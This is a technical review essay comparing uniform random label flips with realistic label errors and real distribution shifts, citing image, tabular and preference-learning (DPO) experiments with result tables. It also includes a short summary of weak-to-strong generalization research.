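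The workers mostly confused similar classes. They swapped trucks and cars at rates of roughly 25 to 30 per cent, and they mistook animals mainly for other animals. The remaining errors looked much like uniform noise at a low rate. In CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, some "errors" were defensible. Workers often chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, but the picture's official label is "flatfish".

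To test whether errors also depend on the individual image, Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five groups by appearance and compared the mistakes across groups. If only the class mattered, the groups would have the same pattern of mistakes, apart from chance variation. They rejected this hypothesis with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶.

They then trained the same methods on human labels and on simulated labels that matched the human rate of confusion between each pair of classes. This class-dependent simulation is more realistic than uniform flipping. The table gives test accuracy for the "worst" set. The last column comes from adding the published differences to the published accuracies.

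| Method | Human errors | Class-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3 | 85.9 |
| CAL | 85.4 | 85.8 |

Forward correction adjusts the loss using estimated rates of confusion between classes, and CAL is a method for instance-dependent noise. With simulated errors, the four methods are within 1.1 points of one another and CAL is last, but with human errors CAL is first, almost 8 points ahead of ordinary training.

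The "worst" set exaggerates the effect, because no labelling project would deliberately keep the wrong answer out of three. With a single worker's labels, ordinary training scored 4.5 to 6 points lower than in the simulation. On CIFAR-100 it scored only 1.2 points lower, and several methods did slightly better with human errors than with simulated ones.

### How far simulated labels are from human ones

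A more realistic simulation uses imperfect models as annotators. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) trained a varied group of "rater" models on part of a dataset and had them label the rest. The models make more mistakes on difficult images and when they have had less training.

Gu and colleagues compared simulated labels with the human labels in CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 for each CIFAR-10 test image. Only 4.8 per cent of the human labels are wrong, so they duplicated wrong ones until the error rates matched. They then measured the total variation distance between the human and simulated labels for each image and averaged it across images.

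| Wrong labels | Uniform flips | Class-dependent flips | Rater models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0% | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.180 |
| 21.7% | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.301 |
| 52.4% | 0.787 | 0.766 | 0.742 |

Uniform flips are the furthest from human labels at each error rate, but labels from rater models are only 13 per cent closer at the lowest error rate and 6 per cent closer at the highest. A benchmark built from rater models is therefore somewhat nearer to human behaviour but still a poor substitute for human labels.

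### When random flips are harder, and when they are easier

Gu and colleagues trained five methods on labels from rater models and on uniformly flipped labels with the same error rate. In the earlier *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019), Jiang, Huang and colleagues compared uniform flips with errors from web searches. They searched Google for images of each class, asked three to five people whether each result belonged to the class, and replaced correct training images with the wrong results. They did this at ten error levels from 0 to 80 per cent, for 100 classes of everyday objects and animals (Mini-ImageNet) and for 196 models of car (Stanford Cars).

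The next table shows the accuracy of ordinary training in both studies. The figures from Jiang and colleagues are the best accuracy that networks trained from scratch reached during training.

| Dataset | Classes | Source of realistic errors | Wrong labels | Uniform flips | Realistic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon (tissue scans) | 2 | Rater models | 23% | 81.6 | 75.7 |
| Cats vs Dogs | 2 | Rater models | 20% | 88.8 | 85.4 |
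| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Rater models | 19% | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Rater models | 48% | 61.9 | 60.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Rater models | 38% | 34.4 | 51.1 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | Web search | 40% | 56.9 | 64.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | Web search | 40% | 40.4 | 77.4 |

Gu and colleagues explain the pattern much as in the scan and dog examples. With two classes, a rater model's mistakes cluster near the boundary and damage the information a learner needs most. But when there are many classes, the model confuses only similar classes with each other, which leaves the other boundaries intact.

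The gap on Stanford Cars probably also reflects the small amount of data. The training set has about 42 photographs of each car, so at 40 per cent noise about 25 per class are labelled correctly. Uniform flips don't change the best prediction, so the drop to 40.4 per cent must come from the difficulty of learning it from so few photographs.

Jiang and colleagues created web errors by replacing the image and keeping the label, so their comparison with uniform flips also changed the features. Many of the new images belonged to none of the classes, and such images may be easy for a network to ignore. To check whether the presence of web images alone mattered, they built a version in which all the images came from the web. Accuracy again varied much less across noise levels than with uniform flips.

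Whether uniform flips or web errors look worse can also depend on when training stops. Jiang and colleagues took a network pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned it on Mini-ImageNet with 60 per cent of the labels wrong. Its best score was 80.5 per cent with uniform flips and 78.6 per cent with web errors. By the end of training, the scores had fallen to 40.9 and 70.3 per cent. Early stopping therefore helps much more with uniform flips than with web errors, so a benchmark that uses uniform flips will overstate its value.

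The same problem affects comparisons between methods. MentorNet gives less weight to training images with a high loss, and Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. On Stanford Cars with 40 per cent wrong labels, fine-tuned networks had these accuracies:

| Method | Uniform flips | Web errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.3 | 82.2 |
| Mixup | 73.6 | 84.8 |
| MentorNet | 80.9 | 81.9 |

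MentorNet outperformed ordinary training by almost 12 points when labels were flipped uniformly, but did slightly worse than ordinary training when the errors came from the web. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on image sets with ten or more classes, methods designed for noisy labels also tended to help less with errors from rater models than with uniform flips. On CIFAR-10 with 19 per cent of labels wrong, for example, Co-teaching gained 13.3 points over ordinary training when the errors were uniform flips and 3.2 points when they came from rater models.

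These benchmarks take much more work than random flips. Jiang and colleagues needed about 800,000 human judgements on 212,588 images, and Gu and colleagues gave up roughly half of each dataset to train their rater models. Uniform flips take almost no effort and work on any labelled dataset, including small tables like those of Lassance and De Bock. The experimenter can set any corruption level, knows which labels are wrong, and can share the random seed so that others get exactly the same errors. A researcher who wants to know only how a method responds to a weaker signal has good reason to prefer uniform flips.

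### Recognising unfamiliar images

Uniform flips could still be useful if they were reliably the worst case, because a method that withstood them would also withstand anything milder. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend them for this purpose. They tested 20 out-of-distribution detectors, which use a trained classifier to flag images unlike its training data, on 396 classifiers. For each set of real labelling errors, they also made two synthetic sets with the same error rate, one uniform and one class-dependent.

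The three kinds of error led to similar classification accuracy, but most detectors did worst with uniform flips. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that a classifier can learn to be less confident about the particular classes or images where errors are concentrated. When errors are spread evenly, it becomes less confident about everything, so familiar images no longer stand out from unfamiliar ones. Similarly, real mistakes may lower Lassance and De Bock's robustness score mainly for difficult cases, whereas uniform flips lower it for nearly all cases.

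Uniform flips are not always the worst case. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report each detector's best score across the classifiers. On CIFAR-100, 18 of the 20 detectors had a higher best score with human errors than with uniform flips. On the shopping images of Clothing1M, 15 of the 20 had a lower best score with real errors. The simplest detector, which uses the probability of the top class, scored 66.0 there with real errors and 73.9 with uniform flips, where guessing would score 50. An experimenter who used only uniform flips on such data would have overestimated most of these detectors.

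### Wrong labels from damaged pictures

In rater-model benchmarks it is hard to tell why a particular label is wrong. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produce errors by damaging the input. Their procedure, called CILN, has four steps:

1. Take a dataset with correct labels and choose one kind of damage, such as blur, fog or low contrast, at one of three severities.
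2. Apply it to every input. Optionally, first remove the inputs that some model already gets wrong when they are undamaged.
3. Show the damaged inputs to a pool of trained models. For CIFAR-10 there are four, of quite different designs. Average their class probabilities to get a soft label.
4. If a method needs a single label, pick one of the models at random for each input and use its prediction.

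The errors have visible causes. As contrast falls, an image of a dog loses the details of the fur and snout, and the remaining outline could belong to a black cat. Specks can close the gaps in a handwritten 5 so that it looks like an 8. Islam and colleagues made 90 such benchmarks from CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and Adult, a table of census records.

For CIFAR-10 they report a smaller distance to human labels than for the rater-model labels of Gu and colleagues, for example 0.133 against 0.180 with about a tenth of the labels wrong. Gu and colleagues published the 0.180 figure and measured it against human labels with added errors, so the two distances may have been measured from different reference labels.

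Islam and colleagues then trained networks on the undamaged CIFAR-10 images with the resulting labels and tested them on clean labels:

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater models, low noise | 10.8% | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Rater models, high noise | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
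| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Severe pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5 | 27.1 | 37.0 |

At low noise, the source of the errors hardly matters. With almost half the labels wrong, Co-teaching is 2.5 points better than ordinary training if rater models made the errors, but 16 points worse if the errors came from lost contrast. Islam and colleagues did not test uniform flips. Gu and colleagues did, at a similar error rate on CIFAR-10, and Co-teaching was 4.2 points ahead. Testing only uniform flips would therefore not have revealed Co-teaching's failure on errors from lost contrast.

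Co-teaching fails because it keeps the examples with the smallest loss, which assumes that wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones. Selecting examples this way works well with uniform flips. With ten classes and ρ = 0.5, a network that has learned the corrupted probabilities gives the true class 0.5 and each wrong class about 0.056. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.69 for a right label and 2.89 for a wrong one, so the small losses identify the right labels.

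When pictures are damaged, many of the errors fall in the same class. Suppose that 60 per cent of the pictures of one kind of bird are labelled "frog" and 40 per cent keep the label "bird". A network that learns these proportions gives "frog" a loss of 0.51 and "bird" a loss of 0.92. Co-teaching then keeps the wrong labels, which have the lower loss, and discards the right ones, and each round of training strengthens the mistake. If the network also trains on the damaged pictures, the wrong labels may match what the pictures now look like, which makes them even easier to fit.

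The labels in the experiment were concentrated in this way. With moderate Gaussian noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24 per cent of the images with that label showed frogs. If frogs originally made up a tenth of the images, about half of the wrong labels were "frog".

Co-teaching also failed when Islam and colleagues removed the images that were already ambiguous before the labels were corrupted. The DivideMix results are harder to interpret, because it scored only about 70 per cent with a tenth of the labels wrong, whereas Wei and colleagues measured 95 per cent with human labels at a similar error rate. Something other than the kind of error seems to have lowered its score. The choice of models in the pool also affects which class the errors concentrate in. CILN includes a table of census records, but the training experiments used only CIFAR-10,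 so they do not show how tree-based classifiers would respond.

### A weaker model as the labeller

Language models now often learn from the judgements of other models. Burns and colleagues (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023) studied what happens when the model providing the labels is weaker than the model learning from them. They used this as an analogy for people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves.

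Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on science questions, using features taken from a language model. The weak supervisor was a linear classifier with access to only some of the features. The student could use all of them, so it could imitate the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it became hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than those labels.

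In a third version, they added random flips to a weak supervisor's labels. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Burns and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning on several sets of labels with the same accuracy. One set came from a weak model, one had random flips, and others had flips on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the questions on which a strong model was most or least sure. The results varied widely. With a weak model's labels, students often improved at first and then learned its errors. Students learned the errors much sooner when the flips were on the longest prompts, and often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random. Burns and colleagues point out that errors that lead to good results, such as random noise, are trivial to find but very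 unlike the human errors they want to study.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a theory of this effect for squared loss and students that are linear in the labels. In the simplest case, a supervisor's squared error splits into a part the student can represent and a part it cannot. The student filters out the second part, so its error is the first part plus the error it would make with perfect labels. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers would result, for example, if the student's error with perfect labels were 2 and the 5 split into parts of 1 and 4, with the student inheriting the 1 in the first situation and the 4 in the second.

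Uniform flips are close to the most favourable case in this theory. No feature predicts which labels are flipped, so a student with enough data can avoid nearly all of the damage. The theory does not cover full fine-tuning of a neural network, but it is consistent with what Burns and colleagues observed.

Random label errors and a model's mistakes can lead to the same conclusion. In *Strength from Weakness*, Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) tested whether many weak labels help a model learn faster from a few clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the weak labels came either from a network with 90 per cent accuracy or from random corruption at about the same error rate. Without weak labels, the model's error fell roughly as the number of clean labels to the power −0.45. With plenty of weak labels, the exponent improved to −0.97 for the network's labels and −0.81 for the randomly corrupted ones, so both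 kinds helped the model learn faster.

### Flipped preference labels

Developers also train language models on preference records, each containing a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses these records to make a model more likely to give the preferred answer. Since there are only two possible labels, uniform corruption swaps the answers with a set probability. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) does this to the training data only, with no other change to the records.

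*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flips labels that compare the strength of two preferences, at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. It rightly treats the first two rates as tests of robustness and the last as a test of what happens without the labels, since randomly flipping half of the labels in a two-class problem leaves them with no information.

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) comes closest to Lassance and De Bock's use of the technique. It presents flipped training preferences as a shift between training and evaluation, and compares ordinary DPO with two robust variants, DrDPO and DPO-PRO. All versions of DPO-PRO did better than the other two methods at high noise. A separate reward model supplied the true preferences, so the experimenters knew which labels were correct.

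When people supply the preferences, the true label is often uncertain. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model's labels differed from the human labels for 25 per cent of HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations, and 20 per cent of TL;DR, a collection of summaries. Reversing those human labels before DPO training improved the results, which suggests that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong at random, a corruption level of 0.2 would raise the share of wrong labels to 35 per cent. If the test labels were wrong at the same initial rate, even a perfect model would score only 75 per cent.

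*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that depend on answer length. The table shows how often a 2.8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same kind of conversations, ranked the preferred answer higher. GAPO is the method the paper proposes.

| Share flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr.DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
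|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Dr.DPO is better than DPO at every level of random flipping. With flips by length, it is far ahead at 10 per cent but behind from 20 per cent onwards, and it ends up below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. DPO's score rises from 51.7 to 54.3 as flips by length increase from 10 to 20 per cent, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but Dr.DPO's deficit of 5 to 7 points is less likely to be.

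A realistic pattern of errors can favour a method too. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates flips that depend on the record and finds that its own method, FA-DPO, does best at every level of flipping. FA-DPO estimates the probability that each preference has flipped, and its estimates closely matched the simulated probabilities. This is a strong result if human errors follow the simulated pattern, but if they don't, FA-DPO may lose much of its lead because it learned to recognise that pattern, as MentorNet did when web errors replaced random ones.

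## Uniform flips compared with shifts found in real data

A method that does well with flipped labels may not do well in a new hospital, and the experiments that come closest to testing this are not encouraging. In one experiment, four methods designed for wrong labels were tested on photographs from an unfamiliar collection, and all did worse than ordinary training. Random flips, like real shifts, make the training labels misleading about the test data. But flips change neither the features nor the best prediction for any record, and real shifts often change both.

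### How much accuracy real shifts cost

Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025), in *Noise-Aware Generalization*, compared methods on image datasets whose pictures come from several sources. They trained each method on all the sources but one, then tested it on new images from those sources and on images from the source they had left out. Each source took its turn as the unfamiliar one. Ordinary training had these accuracies, before any labels were changed:

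| Dataset | Difference between the sources | Familiar sources | Unfamiliar source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Photo collections | 88.5 | 84.6 |
| OfficeHome | Styles of picture, such as photographs and clip art | 80.6 | 65.6 |
| TerraIncognita | Locations of wildlife cameras | 84.1 | 46.3 |
| CHAMMI-CP | Repeats of an experiment on cells | 77.1 | 42.5 |

The size of the accuracy loss is hard to predict from a description of the shift. Wang and colleagues consider the sources of the cell images more alike than the photo collections, because the cell images come from repeats of an experiment in one laboratory with the same equipment. Yet accuracy falls by 35 points on the cell images and by only 4 on the photographs.

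Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found that models performed worse under real shifts in all ten datasets of the *WILDS* collection. These shifts include differences between hospitals and between satellite images from different years. Methods designed for such shifts did not eliminate the drop in performance.

Lassance and De Bock's datasets are tables, and real shifts in tables may be of a different kind. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in the relation between features and label were the most common. Flipping labels also changes this relation, which counts in favour of the procedure. But real changes can be concentrated in particular groups of records, whereas uniform flips change labels at the same rate in every group. Liu and colleagues also looked for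 the groups where the relation had changed most.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared methods on 15 two-class tasks with real shifts. Models that were more accurate on familiar data also tended to be more accurate on shifted data. Ordinary accuracy therefore already helps predict performance after a shift, and a test with flipped labels is useful for this purpose only if it improves the prediction.

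### What flipping leaves out

**Changed populations.** Suppose classifier A correctly classifies 95 per cent of patients under 60 and 80 per cent of older patients, while classifier B correctly classifies 92 and 88 per cent. In a hospital where 80 per cent of patients are under 60, A's overall accuracy is 92.0 per cent and B's is 91.2. In a second hospital, where only 30 per cent are under 60, A's accuracy is 84.5 per cent and B's is 89.2. B is now the better choice, although neither classifier's accuracy within either age group has changed. Flipping labels in the first hospital would shrink A's expected lead on the validation set but would not reverse it.

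A new scanner may produce brightness levels that no training image had, and a new hospital may treat 95-year-olds when the oldest patient in the training data was 80. A decision tree treats a 95-year-old the same as an otherwise identical 80-year-old, whether or not that makes medical sense. Uniform flipping leaves the test features in the same distribution as the training features, so the experiment doesn't show how a method extrapolates.

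Wiles and colleagues describe a training set in which most ellipses are blue and most hearts are red. A network can learn to recognise the shapes by their colour, and it will then fail on test images in which colour and shape are unrelated. If a dataset contains such a cue and the experimenter only flips labels, the cue works as well on the test set as it did in training, so the test doesn't penalise a method that relies on it.

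Prices, diseases and fraud change from year to year, and a model in use is always applied to records newer than its training data. The electricity dataset in Lassance and De Bock's comparison has half-hourly records from an Australian power market between 1996 and 1998, so it may well contain such a shift. Their random splits put records from the whole period into all three parts, so the test data is no newer than the training data.

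**Changes in the best prediction.** More data makes up for uniform flips, but no amount of old data would correct a model for a rise in rents. Uniform flips omit this kind of change, which may be their most serious omission for tabular data, given what Liu and colleagues found about how labels relate to features.

### What flips and real shifts have in common

With both uniform flips and real shifts, some training labels don't fit the relation that holds in testing, and the training data doesn't show which ones. A method that fits its training labels too closely will do worse in testing in either case. The validation set does not help, because it has the same fault as the training set.

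Flipped labels usually lower the validation score, so it underestimates test accuracy, whereas shifts in real data usually make it an overestimate. On TerraIncognita, for example, accuracy on familiar cameras was much higher than accuracy on an unfamiliar one.

Flipped labels also tend to make a model less confident than it should be, whereas a model used in a new hospital risks being too confident. This difference matters for Lassance and De Bock's robustness score, which depends on the model's confidence.

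### Corrupting features, and other artificial shifts

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, created an artificial shift by changing the features of the training records instead of the labels. As in uniform label flipping, they replaced each feature value with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.2, choosing uniformly among the feature's other values.

Uniform flips introduce more errors per record when a dataset has more features. One of the datasets, on the exam results of Portuguese students, has 29 features. At a flip rate of 0.2, its records have almost six wrong values on average, and only about one record in 650 has none. In a dataset with seven features, about a fifth of the records would have no wrong values at the same rate.

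Feature corruption can also change the best prediction, even when it is uniform. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test is positive for 95 of the ill patients and 72 of the healthy ones. Most patients with a positive result are ill, so "ill" is the best prediction for them. The table shows who has a positive result, and their labels, after an experimenter corrupts a fifth of the test results or a fifth of the labels.

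| Training data | Positive result, labelled "ill" | Positive result, labelled "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 72 |
| A fifth of test results wrong | 77 | 223 |
| A fifth of labels wrong | 90 | 77 |

A classifier trained on the corrupted test results predicts that everyone is healthy, so on clean data it misses all 95 ill patients whom the test identifies. The classifier trained on the corrupted labels still makes the best prediction. In this respect feature corruption is closer to a real shift, though faults in real equipment rarely affect every column independently.

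Detavernier and De Bock used the procedure to compare ways of judging which predictions to trust. Some measured uncertainty, for example by the model's own estimate of the probability that it is wrong, and others measured robustness. For each measure, they rejected the least trustworthy predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the rest over all rejection rates. With a naive Bayes classifier and unchanged training data, a local robustness measure, which alters each of the classifier's probability tables, did best on 6 of 14 datasets. With only 50 training records and a corruption rate of 0.2, it did best on 9.

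The rise from 6 to 9 can't be attributed to corrupted features alone, because the training sets had also shrunk. They varied the two separately on the Portuguese student data, where the gap between the robustness and uncertainty measures widened most clearly as feature corruption increased. They found no such trend on some of the other datasets.

Robustness measures also did better than uncertainty measures in the earlier experiment by Detavernier and De Bock, which mixed the training distribution with a random one. As the training sets got smaller and the weight of the random distribution rose, the uncertainty measures got worse while the robustness measures largely held up. The global robustness measure, which alters the model's joint distribution as a whole, did best when data were scarce and the shift was large. That result did not carry over to the 2026 tests with scarce data and corrupted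 features, where the global measure came first on only 1 of 14 datasets. The data had also changed, from four invented features to as many as 29 real ones, so it isn't clear whether the data or the type of shift was responsible.

Flipping labels leaves the features unchanged, so it also cannot test whether patients with unusual features should be rated as less certain. The global measure rates them as much less certain because it depends on the difference between the joint probabilities of the top two classes, which shrinks as the features become rarer. For example, a model might give the two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for each of two patients, one with features that occur once in 100 records and one with features that occur once in 10,000. The difference is 0.008 for the first patient and 0.00008 for the second. Lassance and De Bock's score uses only the ratio of the two class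 probabilities, so the score is 0.89 for both. The global measure's extra caution about unusual patients may be useful in a new hospital but unnecessary in the old one.

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond the Loss Curve* whether the size of a shift predicts the harm it does. They built generative models of cat, dog and wild-animal faces that give the exact probability of each image, so the true class probabilities are known. They measured shifts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an event's probabilities under the two distributions.

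Changing the class frequencies from equal shares to 70, 20 and 10 per cent produced a divergence of 0.293. Accuracy stayed between 97.4 and 97.7 per cent at every degree of imbalance, whereas random pixel noise reduced it to about 77 per cent at a comparable divergence. The divergence for the noisy images is difficult to compute exactly because the models give exact probabilities for the original images but not for the distribution with added noise. However, the difference in accuracy is large enough that a moderate error in that estimate would not matter.

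Khorasani and colleagues did not flip labels, but the divergence for label flips is easy to calculate. If the features determine the class, the clean test distribution has a divergence of −ln(1 − ρ) from the corrupted training distribution. At ρ = 0.25 this is 0.288, almost the same as for their most unequal classes, yet a learner with plenty of data would lose no accuracy. An experimenter who calls ρ = 0.2 (a divergence of 0.22) a "moderate" shift has therefore said very little about how it compares with a moderate change of scanner.

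### Whether the same methods win

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare their 19 methods and found that the best method depended on the type of shift. CycleGAN, which creates extra training images by altering an attribute such as colour, did best when that attribute was correlated with the label only in training. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, did best when some values of the attribute were rare in training.

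On the artificial datasets, pretraining was also among the best methods when some values were missing from training altogether, but it was not the best on either of the two WILDS datasets. For tissue images from different hospitals, the best methods were random alterations of the training images and DANN, which trains a network so that its internal features don't reveal where an image came from. For images from wildlife cameras in different places, two other network designs did best.

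A small change to the task could alter the results. In one dataset of coloured shapes, the methods had trouble recognising shapes in colours they had not seen. When Wiles and colleagues instead had them identify the colour of unseen shapes, every method was almost perfect. Randomly changing the colours of training images was essential on two sets of artificial objects but harmful on the tissue images, where colour presumably carries medical information.

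Under label noise, by contrast, they found the relative performance of the methods "reasonably consistent" as the amount of noise varied. This consistency is useful for studying label noise, but it limits what a label-noise test can predict about real shifts. If the ranking of the methods changes from one real shift to the next, a single ranking obtained with wrong labels can match at most some of those rankings.

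Wang and colleagues make a more direct comparison, testing on unfamiliar sources methods that were designed for wrong labels. Many of the VLCS photographs already have doubtful labels. In LabelMe, one of the four collections, they count 924 of the 1,238 pictures labelled "person" as doubtful, mostly because the picture also shows a car. In the table, ELR, UNICON, DISC and PLM are earlier methods for noisy labels, and SAGM is a method for unfamiliar sources.

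| Method | Familiar collections | Unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5 | 84.6 |
| ELR | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| UNICON | 89.9 | 84.0 |
| DISC | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| PLM | 87.9 | 82.6 |
| SAGM | 91.0 | 87.2 |

Three of the four noisy-label methods did better than ordinary training on familiar collections, but all four did worse than ordinary training on the unfamiliar one. ELR was the best of the four on familiar photographs and the worst on unfamiliar ones.

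Some defences against wrong labels did help after a shift. On the cell images, ELR and PLM were 1 to 2 points better than ordinary training under unfamiliar conditions, while UNICON and DISC were slightly worse. On unfamiliar photographs, adding ELR to SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training, raised the score from 86.2 to 87.9 per cent. But a defence's success with wrong labels on familiar data did not show when it would help after a shift.

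In *Understanding Domain Generalization: A Noise Robustness Perspective*, Qiao and Low (2024) found that several methods designed for data from unfamiliar sources also tolerate label noise better than ordinary training does. This tolerance helped in artificial experiments with false cues, but it did not necessarily make the methods better than ordinary training on real benchmark datasets. Qiao and Low suspect that false cues do less damage in practice than in the artificial experiments.

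### When labels are wrong and the data also shift

Real training data often have both wrong labels and distribution shift, and each can be mistaken for the other. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two pictures labelled "dog". One is an unusual picture of a dog, and a model gives its label a probability of 0.51, for a loss of 0.67. The other is mislabelled, and the model gives its label a probability of 0.52, for a loss of 0.65. A method that uses high loss to find wrong labels cannot tell these pictures apart, though it should discard the second and keep the first, which could help the model handle data from unfamiliar sources.

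UNICON made this kind of mistake on the photo collections. In one example, the pictures it accepted as correctly labelled came mostly from LabelMe, and it treated most of another collection, SUN09, as mislabelled. Doubtful labels make up 60 per cent of LabelMe and 43 per cent of SUN09, so UNICON mostly accepted pictures from the collection with more errors. When labels are flipped uniformly within a single source, a high loss is a good sign of a wrong label, so an experiment of that kind would have made UNICON's approach look sound.

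DL4ND, the method Wang and colleagues propose, uses the differences between sources to relabel suspect images. It compares each one with the average image features of every class in the other sources and gives it the label of the closest class. The idea is that a mislabelled photograph may share a background or colour with images of its wrong class in one source, but is less likely to share them with drawings of that class.

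One test of DL4ND used handwritten digits rotated by four different angles, with 30 per cent of the labels swapped within easily confused pairs such as 1 and 7. The method raised the share of correct labels to 98.1 per cent, compared with 75.7 per cent for a version that made comparisons within one angle and used all images, suspect or not, to compute the averages. Accuracy at an unfamiliar angle rose from 87.9 to 97.8 per cent. On the photo collections, DL4ND alone scored 86.8 per cent on the unfamiliar source, better than ordinary training but slightly behind SAGM. DL4ND needs data from more than one source, so an experimenter with a single dataset and random flips could not test it.

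Wrong labels can also change which method performs best after a shift. The next table shows accuracy on unfamiliar sources before and after Wang and colleagues swapped 40 per cent of the labels between commonly confused classes. ERM++ is an improved form of ordinary training.

| Method | OfficeHome, original labels | OfficeHome, 40% wrong | TerraIncognita, original labels | TerraIncognita, 40% wrong |
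|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.6 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 33.8 |
| SAGM | 69.1 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 30.9 |
| ERM++ | 71.7 | 52.3 | 47.5 | 30.6 |

The methods keep the same order on OfficeHome, but on the wildlife cameras ordinary training moves from last place to first when unfamiliar cameras and wrong labels are combined. Testing either problem alone would not have predicted this, because ordinary training came last both on unfamiliar cameras with the original labels and on familiar cameras with the wrong ones. Its lead is only 3 points on one dataset and may be partly chance. The label errors were also not uniform, so random flips might have given a different order.

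The accuracy losses are not additive either. For ordinary training on TerraIncognita, an unfamiliar camera lowers accuracy by 38 points, and the wrong labels lower it by 31 points on familiar cameras. Together they lower it by 50 points, less than the sum of 69. A classifier that already misclassifies more than half of the unfamiliar images has less accuracy left to lose.

Wrong labels can make a shift more harmful when the training data contain false cues. Suppose there are two classes, shape always reveals the class, and colour agrees with it in 95 per cent of the training images. With clean labels, a rule based on shape fits every training label and a rule based on colour fits 95 per cent of them. When 20 per cent of the labels are flipped (ρ = 0.2), the shape rule fits 80 per cent and the colour rule 77 per cent. Shape's advantage shrinks from 5 points to 3, so a learner with few training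 images is more likely to rely on colour. If it does, it will be right only half the time on test images with random colours. Qiao and Low also found in their analysis that label noise makes ordinary training more vulnerable to false cues.

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data too, as in TableShift. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse this relation, so that the models with the best scores on familiar data do worst after the shift. More data does not fix the problem and may make it worse.

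The results of Wang and colleagues may be an example. They tested 15 methods on both the VLCS photographs and the cell images, which have more label noise. The rank correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources, calculated from their results, is about 0.7 for the photographs and about −0.5 for the cell images, where 1 means the two orders agree and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On the cell images, the most accurate method on familiar sources (78.3 per cent) was third from last on unfamiliar ones (41.5 per cent), and the most accurate on unfamiliar sources (46.6 per cent) scored only 65.5 per cent on familiar ones.

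With 15 methods, a correlation of −0.5 falls just short of the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and several of the methods are variants of one another. The two datasets also differ in many ways besides their noise. But if the reversal is real, it would mislead anyone who picks the single best classifier on a validation set. Flipping labels alone would not reveal this problem, because it does not change the expected order of the classifiers on the validation set.

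### A study that would compare the rankings directly

None of these experiments compares how methods rank under uniform flips with how the same methods rank under a natural shift across many datasets. A study that did so would start with data from several real sources, such as different hospitals or years. The experimenter would train and tune every method on some of the sources, once with clean labels and once with a share ρ of the labels flipped, and then test each version on clean records from both the training sources and the remaining ones.

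The comparison should use each method's drop in accuracy under uniform flips and under the real shift. Raw accuracies would be misleading because a generally strong method tends to score well in every condition, which alone would produce a positive correlation. The drops can also be spuriously correlated if both are calculated from the same clean score, because a lucky result on that score inflates both. Using separate training runs and separate halves of the clean test set for the two drops avoids this.

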